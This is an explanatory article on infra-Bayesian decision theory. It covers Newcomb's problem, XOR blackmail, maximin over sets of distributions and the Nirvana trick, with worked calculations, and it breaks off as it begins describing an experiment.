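# Newcomb-like problems and updateless behaviour in infra-Bayesian agents

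## Predictors that react to a policy, and an agent that plans for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and choose when it cannot describe its world exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions over what may happen, rather than the single distribution a Bayesian agent holds, and chooses the course of action with the best worst case within that set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, have developed the theory since 2020 as part of research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers want.

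One use Kosoy and Appel had in mind for infra-Bayesianism from the start was decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Decision theorists have long argued over problems in which a predictor forecasts what the agent will do and sets up the situation based on that forecast. They call these problems Newcomb-like, after Newcomb's problem, the best known example, and often call the predictor Omega.

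### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega, a very reliable predictor, has already predicted the choice and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

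| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dividing the dollar amounts by 1,001,000 gives utilities between 0 and 1. The top row becomes about 0.999 and 0, and the bottom row becomes 1 and about 0.001.

Two theories of rational choice give opposite answers here. Under both, the agent maximises expected utility. For each state the world might be in, it multiplies the utility of an act in that state by the probability of the state if it acts that way, then adds up the results. The theories differ over how to interpret "if it acts that way". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability, which measures how strongly the act is evidence for the state.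 An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would cause.

Let q be a CDT agent's probability that the million is in the box. Omega has already left, so nothing the agent does now can change q, and the same q applies to both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q dollars. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both boxes without needing to estimate q.

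An EDT agent assigns a different probability to a full box depending on its act, because the act is evidence of what Omega predicted. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, works through the case of an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction. One-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000, or 950,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000, or 51,000. On the scale from 0 to 1, these values are 0.949 and 0.051, so an EDT agent takes one box. It would do the same with a much less accurate Omega. If Omega's accuracy is c, one-boxing is worth more when 1,000,000c > 1,000,000(1 − c) + 1,000, which is true when c is above 0.5005.

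Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers ask us to imagine a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box was full or empty, so the agent may as well take both without waiting for the advice. Two-boxers also argue that one-boxing did not put the million in the box, just as flying business class does not make people rich, even though passengers in business class are richer than those in economy.

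EDT also has an awkward consequence, which the same chapter sets as an exercise. Suppose Omega threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000. An EDT agent pays to avoid seeing them. If it saw the contents, it would take both boxes to get the extra thousand, and a reliable Omega would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. At 95% accuracy, refusing is worth 51,000 in expectation, while paying and then one-boxing is worth 850,000.

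According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender of CDT may grant that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. A theorist who takes this position judges the standing rule to be rational but the act it produces to be irrational.

### Actions and policies

A policy specifies the agent's action after every possible sequence of observations. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so it has only two policies (leaving randomisation aside), one for each act. If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the second box is full or empty before it chooses, so it has four policies, one for each way of assigning actions to the two observations. Suppose one agent always one-boxes, and another one-boxes if it sees a full box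 but two-boxes if it sees an empty one. Both would one-box on seeing a full box. Yet Omega may fill the box for the first agent and leave it empty for the second because they would act differently on seeing it empty, even though the first agent then never sees it empty.

The usual model of an agent in an environment cannot represent a predictor that reacts to the agent's policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, an environment is a function that takes the history of actions and observations, including the latest action, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The policy is not an input, so if two policies have led to the same history and now choose the same action, the distribution must be the same for both. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 post, defines a Newcombian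 problem as a function that instead takes a whole policy and a sequence of observations, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) includes a calculation in which Omega knows the probability p with which the agent one-boxes, and fills the opaque box with probability p. With the payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a full opaque box is worth 2/3 and the transparent box 1/3. For a given p, one-boxing yields 2p/3 on average and two-boxing yields 1/3 + 2p/3, so two-boxing is always the better act by 1/3. The policy as a whole, however, yields p × 2p/3 + (1 − p) × (1/3 + 2p/3), which simplifies to (1 + p)/3. This rises from 1/3 for an agent that always two-boxes to 2/3 for one that always one-boxes.

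Standard learning algorithms make the first of these comparisons. A value-based learner estimates the reward from each action and shifts toward the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. They call such a policy ratifiable. In the game above, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, so the learner either never settles or settles on two-boxing and gets half the reward it could have had.

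Their paper also notes that an ordinary environment can describe Newcomb's problem if Omega predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in a way that Omega fails to foresee. One-boxing is then an action that usually pays a million. So the original puzzle does not by itself show that the usual model is inadequate. The model fails when outcomes depend on the probabilities with which the agent acts, or on what it would do in situations that do not come up.

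An agent's environment can depend on its policy even without a superhuman predictor. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is, and careful driving gives better results. Once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are always careful, drivers begin to cut them off, and journeys take longer. The drivers are responding to the policy, which they know from experience with other cars of the same type. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that an agent that is part of its world should expect other reasoners in that world to be able to think about it.

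### Knightian uncertainty and the maximin rule

An infra-Bayesian agent distinguishes between two kinds of uncertainty. An agent about to toss a fair coin does not know the result but has good grounds for assigning it a probability. When an agent has no such grounds, economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. A Bayesian agent handles both kinds the same way, by choosing a prior, which is a probability distribution that expresses its beliefs before it sees any evidence. An infra-Bayesian agent represents Knightian uncertainty with a set of distributions and assigns no probabilities to the set's members. For a single event, the set may be an interval, such as every probability from 0.3 to 0.45. The set must be convex, which means that any probabilistic mixture of two members is also a member.

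An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected utility to maximise, so it needs another rule. Infra-Bayesian decision theory (IBDT) uses maximin. For each policy, the agent finds the lowest expected utility that any allowed distribution gives, and it then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

chosen policy = argmax over π of [ min over μ in H(π) of E_μ(U) ]

Here π is a policy, H(π) is the set of distributions over outcomes that the hypothesis allows if the agent follows π, and E_μ(U) is the expected utility under the distribution μ. Kosoy and Appel imagine an opponent they call Murphy, who carries out the inner step by picking the allowed distribution that is worst for the agent. Murphy doesn't have to be real, and if he isn't, the agent can expect to do at least as well as its guaranteed value.

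*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one test, which has no predictor, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown process picks both probabilities anew before every pull. Murphy sets them to their minimums, 0.3 and 0.4. An agent that pulls arm 1 with probability r then expects a reward of 0.3r + 0.4(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0. So the agent always pulls arm 2, and its expected reward cannot fall below 0.4 per pull.

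A Bayesian agent needs a prior as well as the two ranges, and the choice of prior can determine which arm it pulls. For example, it pulls arm 1 if it is sure that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. The paper's comparison somewhat favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because the Bayesian agents in it hold extreme priors like this one, each concentrated on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior, which gives the arms average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, also leads to arm 2. The example does show that the infra-Bayesian agent can choose arm 2 without adding a prior to the information in the problem.

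The agent may forgo reward to keep this guarantee. It stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 pays out repeatedly, because under its hypothesis past pulls give no information about the next one, and an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive. If the true probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent will always earn an average of 0.3 less per pull than it would from arm 1.

Aryal and colleagues measured this trade-off in a second experiment, in which the agent can learn. One arm gives a reward more often than the other, but in "risky" worlds it also carries a chance of a catastrophic loss. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is safe or risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out 99% confident that its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior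 did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

The agent can hold several hypotheses, each a set of distributions, and weight them with an ordinary prior. Murphy can choose only among the distributions within each hypothesis, so the value of a policy is the weighted average of its worst cases. Suppose the agent gives weight 3/4 to the two ranges above, and weight 1/4 to a second hypothesis on which arm 1 pays with probability exactly 0.9 and arm 2 with probability exactly 0.5. Arm 1 is now worth 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45, and arm 2 is worth 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.425. The agent therefore pulls arm 1, even though arm 1 has the lower worst case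 under the first hypothesis. If each hypothesis contains just one distribution, this reduces to ordinary Bayesian choice.

Both the sets of distributions and the worst-case rule predate Kosoy and Appel's work. Imprecise probability, the study of beliefs that a single distribution cannot express, has a long literature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists applications from statistics to engineering. The standard reference for choosing by the worst case over a convex set of priors is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). An agent with a set of distributions could also use rules other than maximin, and Troffaes's *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (2018) compares it with five of them, including one that chooses by the best case. Kosoy regards the link to reinforcement learning and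 a generalisation of the sets as new.

### Worlds that the agent cannot model

A weakness in learning theory originally motivated infra-Bayesianism, which treats predictors as one instance of that weakness. Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true world exactly. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions converge on what actually happens. Without it, convergence is not guaranteed in general, and a Bayesian agent can become confident in something false.

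Diffractor and Vanessa argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that the assumption must fail for a generally intelligent AI. An agent can only use hypotheses that take less computation than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, and may contain other, more complex agents, so the agent can't describe the world exactly. They therefore propose the more modest aim that the agent should be able to learn some simple property of the world and benefit from it, even though it can't describe the rest.

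One illustration is an endless string of bits in which every other bit is 0 and the rest come from a process too complex to compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the remaining bits too, and these may be badly wrong. Averaging over many hypotheses does not help, because the result is still a single distribution that assigns definite probabilities to those bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all distributions in which every other bit is 0. The agent plans for the worst distribution in this set, which is the one Murphy would choose. It will therefore accept a bet that the predictable bits are 0, because that bet is good even in the worst case, but turn down a roughly fair bet on the others.

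Kosoy connected this with predictors in a March 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. Suppose Omega can compute what the agent will do. If one of the agent's hypotheses described Omega exactly, the agent could find out what Omega predicts and do the opposite, which contradicts the assumption that Omega predicts correctly. The agent therefore cannot exactly model a predictor that exactly models the agent. A world containing such a predictor is never among the agent's hypotheses, so doing well against predictors becomes a special case of doing well in worlds too complex to model.

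The difficulty arises because the agent would have to run its model of Omega, which includes running a model of itself, while it is still deciding. Self-reference alone is not an obstacle, since a computer program can contain a complete description of its own code. The argument applies only to strong predictors. An ordinary hypothesis may well be able to describe an acquaintance who guesses right 60% of the time from a few known habits, and with the payoffs above, 60% accuracy is enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. Unrealizability is therefore a good reason to want a theory that can leave a predictor's workings unspecified, but it does not apply to every Newcomb-like problem.

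An infra-Bayesian agent can leave Omega's prediction to Murphy, as it does with the bits it does not understand. Diffractor and Vanessa noticed that the agent's policy can then influence which environment it ends up in. Each environment in the agent's set still responds only to actions taken, as in the usual model, but Murphy knows the agent's whole policy when picking among them.

### The claim about the paradoxes

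Kosoy and Appel say they worked on the first posts for five months before August 2020. Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled out the proof sketches and wrote the text. The posts replaced a scattered series on "incomplete models". Their notation is now out of date, and a note added later at the top refers newcomers to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction by Brittany Gelb.

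In the 2021 interview, Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes", then narrowed this to at least a very large class of them. The argument against the older theories was that CDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem, while EDT gets that one right but fails in XOR blackmail, where a truthful blackmailer's decision to send a letter depends on how the recipient would respond to it. Both fail in counterfactual mugging, where Omega tosses a fair coin and on heads asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays $1 million, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $499,950 on average, and one that would refuse can expect nothing. After the coin lands heads, however, a CDT or EDT agent sees only a loss of $100 and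 refuses.

Two earlier proposals were meant to succeed in all of these cases. An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Functional decision theory belongs to a family of theories in which, according to *Newcomb's Problem* on the AI Alignment Forum, an agent decides as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm, an output that Omega's prediction also depends on. Kosoy objected that nobody had given these ideas a complete mathematical form, and claimed that infra-Bayesianism is the first to do so. For this claim to hold, the agent's choices must be right and must follow from the formalism alone. The second requirement is met only if hypotheses that respond only to actions can express a predictor of policies, and if the agent still wants to carry out its policy after the coin has landed.

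Kosoy told Filan that the method works only under a condition that she and Appel call pseudocausality. Roughly, this means that what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero must not affect what happens. One version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes violates this condition. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* contains worked examples in which IBDT is optimal where EDT or CDT is not, but its general theorem gives only a sufficient condition under which an infra-Bayesian agent can approximate the best decision.

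## How a predictor is written into a hypothesis

The environments in an infra-Bayesian hypothesis respond only to the agent's actions, but Omega responds to its whole policy. Kosoy and Appel resolved this mismatch in 2020 with a construction they call the Nirvana trick. It replaces one environment that depends on the agent's policy with a family of environments that do not, and Murphy then chooses among them.

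### One copy of the world for each prediction

The construction starts from a description of the problem that takes a policy as an input, along with the history and action that an ordinary environment takes. Fixing the policy leaves an ordinary environment, which depends only on the history and the action. Similarly, fixing y at 3 turns f(x, y) = x + y into a function of x alone. Repeating this for every policy produces one environment per policy, each describing a world in which Omega has predicted that policy.

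The agent's hypothesis contains two copies of Newcomb's problem. In one, Omega predicted one-boxing and the opaque box is full. In the other, Omega predicted two-boxing and the box is empty. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which copy is real.

With only these two copies, the agent would two-box. Murphy would answer either choice with the empty box, leaving a one-boxer with nothing and a two-boxer with $1,000. Murphy can do this because the copies allow a one-boxing agent to be paired with a prediction of two-boxing, which a perfect Omega would never make. The construction therefore adds a rule that an action that differs from the one the fixed policy prescribes counts as a contradiction and gives the agent the best possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel picture that outcome as an imaginary state of maximal reward, which they call Nirvana.

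With $1,001,000 as utility 1, the agent's options now look like this:

| | Copy in which Omega predicted one-boxing | Copy in which Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.999 | contradiction | 0.999 |
| Two-box | contradiction | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids the contradictions. He picks the copy with the full box if the agent's policy is to one-box and the copy with the empty box if it is to two-box. His pick matches the policy, as a correct prediction would. One-boxing is worth 0.999 and two-boxing 0.001, so the agent takes one box.

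At no point does the agent have to simulate Omega, because Murphy picks the copy with the agent's policy in view.

In this problem the infra-Bayesian agent reaches the same result as an EDT agent who is certain that Omega predicts correctly, because both compare only the two cases where the prediction matches the action. The two theories give different results when the agent observes something before it acts, as in XOR blackmail.

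Kosoy and Appel's 2020 version considers only deterministic policies, for two reasons. First, if a contradiction is worth an infinite reward, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its boxes has an even chance of a contradiction in each copy. Murphy then cannot keep the agent's expected reward finite, and the calculation breaks down. Second, a randomised policy presupposes a supply of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or tamper with. Kosoy and Appel prefer to treat randomising as an action in which the agent consults a random number generator that is part of the environment, and that generator may be biased, insecure or unavailable.

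### Belief functions and missing probability

A belief function is a hypothesis that maps each policy to the set of distributions over destinies allowed under that policy. A destiny is a complete sequence of actions and observations. A single ordinary environment gives one distribution over destinies for each policy, because the policy determines the actions and the environment determines the probability of each observation. A set of environments gives a set of distributions for each policy. A formal version published in 2025 uses the term "law" for the same kind of map.

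Contradictions require a small extension, because an agent may depart from the predicted policy in some destinies and not in others. Suppose that in one copy the agent has a 0.6 chance of ending with outcome A, a 0.3 chance of ending with outcome B, and a 0.1 chance of reaching a point where its action differs from the predicted one. Nothing follows a contradiction, so the 2025 version leaves out the last 0.1. The result is a contribution, which assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. The amount by which the total falls short of 1 is the probability of a contradiction.

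Since a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome, it has utility 1, and the value of a contribution θ is

value of θ = Σ θ(x) U(x) + (1 − Σ θ(x)) × 1

where the sums run over all outcomes x. If A has utility 0.5 and B has utility 0, the contribution in the example is worth 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.4.

The 2025 version works with loss, which is 1 minus utility, so a loss of 0.01 is a utility of 0.99. Its agent minimises the greatest expected loss, and the missing probability adds no loss. In either form, the contribution that assigns 0 to every outcome means that a contradiction is certain, and it has utility 1 whatever the agent cares about. The symbol ⊥ stands for the set that contains only this contribution.

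Murphy now picks from a set of contributions. In the 2025 version, this set must be convex and must include its limit points and the zero contribution. For every contribution in the set, it must also include all smaller ones, meaning those that give no event a higher probability. This last condition is there for mathematical convenience. The smaller contributions are useless to Murphy, because making a contribution smaller moves probability from ordinary outcomes to the contradiction, which can only help the agent. Adding them to a set therefore never changes the agent's choice.

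Such sets are called "fuzzy" because a distribution can belong to one to a degree. The degree is the largest number p, up to 1, such that the set still contains the distribution after all its probabilities are multiplied by p. In the two-armed example of the previous section, a distribution is either in a set or not, and infra-Bayesians call sets of this kind "crisp".

### The 2025 version

The 2025 version builds its belief functions from a model called a fuzzy supra-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world is in some hidden state, each action moves it to a new state with known probabilities, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. A fuzzy supra-POMDP replaces each distribution in a POMDP with a set of contributions, and Murphy picks from the set.

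In a problem with a predictor, each state consists of the policy that Omega has predicted and the observations made so far in the episode. The agent sees only the latest observation, so the prediction stays hidden from it. At the start, the observation history is known to be empty, but the predicted policy is completely uncertain. The initial set therefore contains every distribution over policies, and Murphy may pick any of them.

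What happens after an action depends on which of three cases applies:

| Case | What follows |
|---|---|
| The episode is still running and the action is the one the predicted policy prescribes | The prediction stays the same, and the next observation occurs with the probability that the problem gives it under that policy |
| The episode is still running and the action differs from the prescribed one | A contradiction (⊥) |
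| The episode has ended | A new episode begins, again with total uncertainty about the predicted policy |

The probabilities in the first row come straight from the function that defines the Newcombian problem, so anyone who can write down that function can produce the model mechanically, without deciding case by case which outcomes to rule out.

Given the state, these rules depend only on the agent's action. The dependence on the policy is now in the hidden part of the state, which Murphy sets at the beginning of the episode. A copolicy is a complete plan for Murphy's choices. A policy and a copolicy together determine one contribution over destinies. Collecting these contributions for every copolicy and closing the set under the conditions above gives the belief function.

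In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a one-boxer always gets $1 million and a two-boxer always gets $1,000. The 2025 version therefore gives $1 million utility 1 and $1,000 utility 0, and doesn't need a utility for $1,001,000.

Suppose the agent one-boxes. If the state contains a prediction of one-boxing, the agent gets the million, which is worth 1. If the state contains a prediction of two-boxing, the agent's action contradicts it, which is also worth 1. For a two-boxer, a prediction of one-boxing leads to a contradiction worth 1, and a prediction of two-boxing leads to $1,000, worth 0. So:

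value of one-boxing = min(1, 1) = 1

value of two-boxing = min(1, 0) = 0

The agent one-boxes. On this scale, $1 million is as good for the agent as a contradiction, so Murphy gains nothing by predicting a one-boxer correctly. This tie does not affect the agent's choice. The resulting belief function is equivalent to that of an ordinary environment in which taking one box makes the million appear. The agent can act as if its choice filled the box without having a view on what physically put the money there.

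### XOR blackmail

Newcomb's problem uses little of the machinery, because a wrong prediction always leads to a contradiction. In XOR blackmail, a wrong prediction may or may not be revealed, so the hypothesis must include contributions whose total probability is less than 1.

The agent owns a house that has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can predict the agent perfectly. The blackmailer may send a letter that demands $1,000 and states that exactly one of two things is true:

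- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

The blackmailer sends the letter if and only if this statement is true. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) An agent whose policy is to pay therefore gets the letter only when it has no termites, which is 99% of the time, while an agent whose policy is to refuse gets it only when it has termites, which is 1% of the time. The policy determines which of the two situations brings a letter, but it doesn't affect whether the agent has termites.

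Let losing nothing have utility 1 and losing $1 million have utility 0, so that losing $1,000 has utility 0.999. The two policies are then worth:

paying: 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.98901

refusing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Refusing is better by 0.00099, or $990 on average, which is the $1,000 demand multiplied by the 99% chance that a payer receives the letter.

An EDT agent still pays. After receiving the letter, it reasons that, since the letter is true, paying implies that there are no termites and that it loses only $1,000, while refusing implies that there are termites and that it loses $1 million. Paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, but it is excellent evidence that there are none. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) contains an earlier version of the problem, in which a researcher who has read the source code of a wealthy stock-trading AI sends it a similar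 message about a possible scandal and asks for $100 million. An AI that reasons evidentially pays and loses the money needlessly.

Defenders of EDT have tried to repair it by letting the agent reconsider after it learns what it is about to do, in the hope that the act then provides no further evidence. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that this does not help in XOR blackmail, because an EDT agent pays even when it already knows that it will. Such an agent expects a house free of termites, but refusing would still be evidence of termites. The timing of the decision matters more. An EDT agent that chose a policy before any letter could arrive would compare 0.98901 for paying with 0.99 for refusing, and would choose to refuse.

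A CDT agent refuses to pay even after receiving the letter. The termites are either there or not, and paying can't change that, so it would waste $1,000. Refusing is the right choice, but *Functional Decision Theory* points out that the reasoning is odd. A CDT agent with termites imagines that if it had paid, it would still have received the letter. The letter would then have been false, which the problem rules out.

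CDT thus chooses wrongly in Newcomb's problem, and EDT does so in XOR blackmail. We can find what IBDT recommends by letting Murphy pair each policy with either prediction.

An agent that pays gets 0.98901, as before, when the prediction is correct. If the prediction is that it will refuse, the letter comes only if there are termites. With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, and the agent loses nothing. With probability 0.01 the letter arrives and the agent pays, contrary to the prediction. That 0.01 is removed from the contribution, which now adds up to 0.99, and the contradiction adds 0.01 × 1 to its value.

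An agent that refuses gets an expected utility of 0.99 if the prediction is correct. If the prediction is that it will pay, the letter comes whenever there are no termites. The letter then arrives with probability 0.99 and the agent refuses, which contradicts the prediction, so this time 0.99 of the probability disappears. Only the 0.01 chance of termites without a letter is left, and it has utility 0.

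| | Blackmailer predicted payment | Blackmailer predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.98901 | 0.99 + 0.01 missing = 1 | 0.98901 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0.99 missing = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Murphy could also mix the two predictions, but an average of two numbers is never below the lower one. The agent's worst-case value is therefore 0.99 if it refuses and 0.98901 if it does not. These are also the true values of the two policies, and the agent refuses because 0.99 is higher.

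The amount of missing probability depends on how often the agent faces a situation that tests the prediction. When no letter arrives, the agent makes no decision, so a wrong prediction about its answer is not tested. A wrong prediction is tested 1% of the time if the agent is a payer and 99% of the time if it is a refuser. In some problems a harmful wrong prediction is never tested, so no probability goes missing and Murphy can mispredict freely. The construction fails on these problems, and the pseudocausality condition excludes them.

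### The value of a contradiction

The construction works only if Murphy would rather predict correctly than let the agent reach a contradiction. Kosoy and Appel considered more than one way to set the value of a contradiction, and the choice affects which problems the agent can handle.

In Kosoy and Appel's 2020 treatment, a contradiction ended the history and brought an infinite reward, called Nirvana. Any chance of exposing a wrong prediction, however small, made that prediction infinitely good for the agent, so Murphy never risked one. This is the most powerful option, but it made the mathematics awkward. Kosoy and Appel had to exclude randomised policies and adapt the measures in their theory, which can assign negative weight to some events. A negative weight on Nirvana would have been worth minus infinity, and an agent that plans for the worst case could not have ranked its options.

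They also described a milder option, in which the agent receives a reward of 1, the maximum per step, at every step after the contradiction. They considered this cleaner and closer to learning theory. However, it is too weak to deter Murphy if the contradiction is very improbable or far in the future. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Rewards after the first 20 steps then make up 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the total it could earn. A contradiction at that point can raise its overall utility by at most 0.12, and Murphy may do more damage than that in the first 20 steps.

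Appel's 2021 reworking of the theory allowed a contradiction to give the whole history utility 1, and the 2025 version does the same. The timing of the contradiction no longer matters. If the agent faces a problem twice, a contradiction in the second episode also cancels the loss from the first.

Its probability still matters. Suppose a policy is worth v when Omega predicts it correctly. A wrong prediction leads to a contradiction with probability ε, and otherwise leaves the agent with an average utility of u. The wrong prediction is then worth (1 − ε)u + ε to the agent. Murphy has no reason to prefer it as long as this is at least v, which means

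ε ≥ (v − u) / (1 − u)

For v = 0.9 and u = 0.5, the chance of exposure must be at least 80%. With an infinite reward, any chance above zero would be enough. The refuser in XOR blackmail has v = 0.99, u = 0 and ε = 0.99, which meets the condition exactly, so both entries in its row of the table are 0.99. When the chance of exposure in a single episode is too low, repeating the episode can sometimes make up for it.

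### The objection that Nirvana is ad hoc

Some readers of the theory have objected that its solution to Newcomb's problem assumes its conclusion. They argue that the modeller gives impossible cases an enormous value so that the agent will ignore them, and could just as well have removed them. Others have pointed out that Newcomb's problem already specifies what happens after a wrong prediction. An agent that takes one box when Omega expected two gets nothing, and replacing that outcome with an infinite reward seems to change the problem.

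Changing the payoffs is harmless if Omega is perfect, because a one-boxer never finds the box empty and the new value replaces the payoff of an event that can't occur. If Omega sometimes errs, the errors can occur and must keep their payoffs, so the modeller includes them in the problem's probabilities. For an Omega that is right 95% of the time, a one-boxer finds the million with probability 0.95 and nothing with probability 0.05, and neither result counts as a contradiction.

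Ruling out the impossible cases would be enough in Newcomb's problem. In XOR blackmail it is less clear which cases to rule out. A world in which the blackmailer wrongly expects a refusal is consistent with everything a payer does until a letter arrives, and 99% of the time none does. Ruling out every combination of a policy with a different prediction would give the right answer. But this would require comparing whole policies, including the parts the agent never acts on, and the construction was meant to use only environments that respond to actions.

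In 2021 Appel offered a more general defence of the maximal value, arguing that it follows from the worst-case rule and needs no separate assumption. If Murphy can choose among possibilities worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 to the agent, the worst case is 0.2. Ruling out the first possibility raises the worst case to 0.5, and ruling out the second raises it to 0.7. Removing options from Murphy can never lower the worst case. A contradiction removes all of them, and the worst case over an empty set is, by convention, infinity. This is because the worst case is defined as the greatest number that no member of the set falls below, and if the set has no members, every number qualifies. If utilities can only lie between 0 and 1, the greatest number available is 1. The infinite reward of 2020 and the utility of 1 are therefore the same idea applied to an unbounded and a bounded scale. Appel traced much of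 the clumsiness of the 2020 treatment to combining an infinite reward with the bounded scale, which had required treating Nirvana as a special kind of event.

Appel also showed that the contradiction rule follows automatically when the agent starts from a hypothesis about the whole world, including its own actions. In Newcomb's problem, such a hypothesis could contain just two destinies, "the agent one-boxes and gets $1 million" and "the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000", with total uncertainty between them. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent updates on the fact that it one-boxes. The first destiny survives and is worth 1. The second contradicts that fact, so it is eliminated and also counts as 1. For two-boxing, the values are 1 and 0. These are the same values as in the 2025 calculation, obtained without copying the environment or using Nirvana.

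The update could give a ruled-out destiny a value other than 1, and Appel used a small example to show why 0 would be a bad choice. Suppose the set contains two distributions, which give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the event then occurs. Let the agent's expected utility after the event be 0.5 under both. If everything the event ruled out counts as 0, the distributions are worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Murphy picks the 0.1, so the agent's decisions depend on the distribution that did worse at predicting the event. If the ruled-out part counts as 1, the values are 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Murphy picks the 0.6, so the distribution that predicted the event better determines what the agent expects. This argument applies when the agent updates on its own action or policy. After an ordinary observation, the agent instead values the ruled-out branches by its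 actual utility function.

Appel's defence depends on accepting the worst-case rule. Kosoy has confirmed that an agent that planned for the best case could make the same choice in Newcomb's problem if contradictions were infinitely bad. The imagined helper who picks the best possibility for such an agent would avoid wrong predictions for the same reason that Murphy does. Mixing the two approaches fails. If an agent planned for the worst case and contradictions were infinitely bad, for example, Murphy would mispredict every policy, and all of them would look equally bad. So the value of a contradiction isn't arbitrary once the decision rule is chosen, but the predictor problems alone don't justify choosing the worst-case rule. Kosoy uses it because it guarantees the agent a minimum expected utility whenever the true environment fits one of its hypotheses and the agent can learn those hypotheses.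 The defence also doesn't show that rewarding contradictions is harmless. An agent with a badly chosen hypothesis may try to act against a prediction because it expects the best possible outcome from doing so.

### Writing the dependence in directly

A programmer who already knows how a predictor works can skip the copies. Aryal and colleagues did this when they tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. They gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and let the distribution over outcomes depend explicitly on the policy. Their transparent box holds $1, and their opaque box holds $10 or nothing.

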